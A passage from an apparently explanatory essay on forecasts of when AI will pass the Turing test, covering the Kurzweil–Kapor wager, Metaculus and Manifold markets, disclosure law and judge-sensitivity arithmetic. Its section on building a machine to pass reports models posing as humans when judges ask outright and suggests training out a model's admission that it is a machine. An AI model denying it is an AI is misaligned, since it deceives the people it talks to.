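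Kapor's argument can't support a particular date. If its premises are sound, a machine without a body will fail in 2050 as well as in 2029, and if the third premise is false, the argument gives no reason to expect success in 2035 rather than 2028. A forecast that machines will pass a few years after the deadline needs other grounds, such as the time it takes to fix the remaining faults. Kapor had not conceded by June 2026, when people were still trading on the outcome.

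### What forecasters expect

Metaculus combines its users' predictions into a community forecast. On Manifold, people use play money to trade shares in an outcome, and the price serves as the probability.

In May 2020, Barnett (2020) asked Metaculus forecasters, in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, whether a machine would pass the wager's test. In October 2025, 525 of them gave a machine an 85% chance of passing before 2030. The Metaculus forecast had been about 88% when Manifold's *AGI When?* opened, so the arrival of models that pass in short chats had barely changed it.

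Manifold traders have been less confident. In July 2025 they gave Kurzweil a 60% chance in *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*. That November, Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* listed two other markets on the same event at 52% and 55%. The largest market, which Daniel Reeves created, was at 54% in June 2026, with 985 traders.

In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters thought a pass of the long, informed, adversarial test was as likely as not by 10 May 2029, their median date. The published range, from November 2026 to October 2033, covers the middle half of the probability, which leaves a one-in-four chance of a pass before the range and the same chance of one after it. In August 2025, forecasters had given a 1.5% chance of a pass after 2100.

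If the probability between May 2029 and October 2033 is spread evenly, forecasters gave the long, informed, adversarial Metaculus test about a 54% chance of being passed before 2030, compared with 85% for the wager's test. The likely reasons for the gap are that the Metaculus test has expert judges and that nobody has promised to hold it. The two questions also had different forecasters, which may account for some of the gap. The pass marks don't explain it, since a perfect imitator would be more likely to pass the Metaculus test.

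The 85% is also hard to justify on its own terms. Even a perfect imitator has a 92% chance of passing at least one of a session's three trials but only a 59% chance of passing at least two, and the rules don't specify how many it needs to pass. With a single session, 85% makes sense only if one pass is enough and the forecaster is more than 90% sure that the session will take place with a machine that good. A machine that seems more human than people do, as GPT-4.5 did to its judges, could have a higher chance of passing, and so could one that gets several attempts. But many forecasters were probably answering the simpler question of whether AI will be good enough.

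The October 2025 forecast for the long test needs adjusting. Forecasters gave a one-in-four chance of a pass before a date that has now gone by, and no published test has met the conditions. If we remove that quarter of the probability and change nothing else, the new median is the date that had 62.5% of the original probability before it. That date is halfway between May 2029 and October 2033, around the middle of 2031.

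That adjustment treats a year without a test like a year of failed tests, so it probably goes too far. Other forecasts moved earlier. In June 2026, the Metaculus median for the first "weakly general" AI system, a milestone that includes an easier Turing test, was June 2028. Later in 2026, it was September 2027, and the median for the first general AI system was November 2030. A general AI system has to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test and meet three other criteria, so forecasters should expect a pass by then, unless they think a developer's statement will settle the question first.

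| Test | Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five minutes, average judge right at most 70% of the time | Turing | 1950 | About 2000 |
| No questions barred | Turing | 1952 | 2052 or later |
| Kurzweil–Kapor wager | Kurzweil | 2002 | By the end of 2029 |
| Kurzweil–Kapor wager | Metaculus forecasters | October 2025 | 85% before 2030 |
| Kurzweil–Kapor wager | Manifold traders | June 2026 | 54% by the end of 2029 |
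| Long, informed, adversarial test | Metaculus forecasters | October 2025 | Median of May 2029 |
| Two-hour adversarial test and three other criteria | Metaculus forecasters | Second half of 2026 | Median of November 2030 |
| "High quality" adversarial test | Manifold traders | May 2026 | Mean of 2046 |

### Manifold's mean of 2046

Manifold's forecast in the last row appears about fifteen years later than all the others, partly because *AGI When?* displays a probability-weighted mean. A few distant years can raise a mean far above the median.

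When the page displayed 2031, for example, a puzzled trader added up the probabilities for 2025 to 2029 and got 62%, which put the median no later than 2029. Both numbers were right because 2031 was the mean. If the probability in those years averaged out to 2027, the other 38% must have averaged about 2037, since 0.62 × 2027 + 0.38 × 2037 is roughly 2031. The traders also treat "2049" as meaning 2049 or later. Without that cutoff the mean would be later, since even a 1% chance of the year 3000 adds about ten years.

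However, this can't explain a mean of 2046. If half the probability lay in 2030 or earlier and the rest in 2049, the mean would be no later than about 2040. For the mean to be 2046 with no probability beyond 2049, the median would have to be 2043 or later.

The mean of 2046 in *AGI When?* contradicts the 54% in Reeves's market a month later. *AGI When?* is a market on the year in which a system will exist that could pass a high-quality test, and it gives the wager's test as an example. If a machine has a 54% chance of passing that test by the end of 2029, the chance that a machine able to pass it will exist by then should be at least 54%. A trader could profit by betting on one market against the other, and a persistent gap like this usually means that few people are paying attention to at least one of them. The mean had been 2031 in April 2025, and nothing that happened to AI in the following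 year would justify moving it fifteen years later, so it is safer to ignore the 2046 figure.

### Whether anyone will hold the test

One trader on *AGI When?* asked when the tests would take place and how anyone could know that current AI wouldn't already pass. Another answered that no tests seemed to be planned, and that the most likely way to settle such questions was for somebody to concede the bet.

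The wager has an advantage over the other tests because the Long Now Foundation is supposed to arrange a final session in 2029. Only the foundation's own test and announcement count for Manifold's question on the bet, so even a strong result in a university experiment wouldn't settle it. The foundation still has to find a committee, judges, human witnesses and somebody to enter a machine.

A forecast of the wager is therefore a product of at least two probabilities. Suppose Ann is 90% sure that the session will take place but thinks a machine would have only a 60% chance of passing it. Her forecast is 0.9 × 0.6 = 54%, the same as the price in Reeves's market. Ben is only 60% sure that the session will take place but thinks a machine would have a 90% chance of passing, so his forecast is also 54%. They would see no reason to trade with each other, even though they disagree about the technology.

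Ann's and Ben's forecasts would diverge if the foundation named the judges and booked a date, with Ann's rising to 60% and Ben's to 90%. Ben's would also rise more if, in one out of four cases where no session took place, Kapor conceded and the foundation announced Kurzweil as the winner. That would add ten points to Ben's forecast, bringing it to 64%, and only two and a half to Ann's.

Metaculus's 85% is consistent with a forecaster being about 95% sure that the session will take place and 90% sure that the machine will pass if it does. Much of the gap between the two sites could come from doubts like Ben's, and the gap would then be weak evidence of what people expect of machines. Neither site asks for the two probabilities separately.

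The Metaculus long test has no sponsor and no deadline. A forecaster who expects machines to be good enough to pass in 2028 might still choose a date in the 2030s, because someone first has to pay experts for hundreds of hours of judging, or at least enough to make a report credible. Companies have little to gain by paying for this, since failure would be embarrassing and success would advertise that their product can deceive experts.

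### Whether anyone will build a machine to pass it

A trader who expects Kurzweil to lose on a technicality argues that nobody will ever train an AI to lie as much as the test requires. Companies do train their assistants to be honest.

So far this has been a weak obstacle, because models did not have to be trained to lie. GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and LLaMa all played human characters when prompted to, even though some judges asked outright whether the witness was human. A two-hour test might be harder, since a judge could keep insisting on an honest answer or pretend to be in distress, and a model trained to be careful with upset people might admit that it is a machine. But a team could train that habit out of an open model such as LLaMa, which anyone can download and then prompt or retrain without asking Meta's permission for each experiment.

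The bigger problem may be a lack of interest in preparing a machine for the test. A machine capable enough to pass in 2029 might still need months of work on skills that have no other use, such as hiding knowledge that an electrician wouldn't have. Kurzweil's side has a reason to pay for that work, but the prize is only $20,000 and goes to charity.

Disclosure laws could reduce the interest further. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems so that anyone dealing directly with one is informed that it is an AI, unless this is obvious. The Act, as adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this requirement. A company whose phone agent must introduce itself as a machine has less reason to remove the last signs that it is one, though customers may still prefer a natural voice.

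The law is unlikely to stop anyone from holding a Turing test. The Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, and the judges in such a test already know that one of the candidates is a machine. The law also won't stop criminals, who have the strongest reason to hide that a caller is a machine and are willing to break the rules. Disclosure rules might delay a pass in the wager a little by making human imitation less profitable, but they don't change people's ability to tell without being told.

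### From fifteen minutes to two hours

Forecasters also disagree about how well success in a short test predicts success in a long one. One trader in Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* bet against AGI because they thought passing the long test would take true AGI. On this view, GPT-4.5's success at small talk is nearly irrelevant. Others think a longer test mostly just gives the judge more evidence, so models should pass it fairly soon after they pass the short one.

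The second view allows a rough calculation. If exchanges carry independent evidence, a judge's total sensitivity after n exchanges is d′√n. Going from fifteen minutes to two hours multiplies n by eight, so to do as well in two hours as it did in fifteen minutes, the machine has to cut d′ by a factor of √8 (about 2.8), or one and a half halvings.

Zhao and colleagues' short-story experiment gives the only hint of how long a halving takes. Between GPT-4, from March 2023, and GPT-5, from August 2025, people's d′ fell by about 43% when they had to find the machine's answer and by about 75% when they had to find the human's. At those rates, d′ halves about every three years on the first task and every fourteen months on the second, so one and a half halvings would take between about two and four and a half years. Counting from GPT-5's release, sometime between mid-2027 and early 2030 a model would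 do as well in two hours as GPT-5 did in fifteen minutes.

This range is close to the Metaculus dates but too shaky to support them. It is based on two models answering a psychology test without trying to seem human. It also assumes that a longer test only adds more of the same evidence, though a good judge would use the extra time for tasks that don't fit into a short chat.

The calculation also assumes that judges stay as they are. If machines improve fast enough to halve unchanging judges' d′ every two years, they catch up in three years. If judges meanwhile get better at reading the evidence, so that their d′ against any given machine rises by 25% a year, catching up takes more than eight years. If it rises by 42% a year, machines never catch up.

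Ordinary people seem to learn much more slowly than developers do. Readers of the short stories were still looking for the signs of older chatbots when they judged GPT-5's writing. People rarely find out whether they were right about a stranger online, so they have little chance to correct themselves, while a developer can read the transcripts of lost games and change the prompt the same afternoon.

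Experts may do better, since they study new models as soon as these are released and can check their guesses. This is a good reason to expect machines to take longer to pass the Metaculus test, which requires every judge to be an expert on current AI, than the wager's test, which doesn't require any expert judges. Programs such as GPTZero, which developers can retrain on each new model's output, might be able to tell machines from people for even longer, but the wager's judges aren't allowed to use them.
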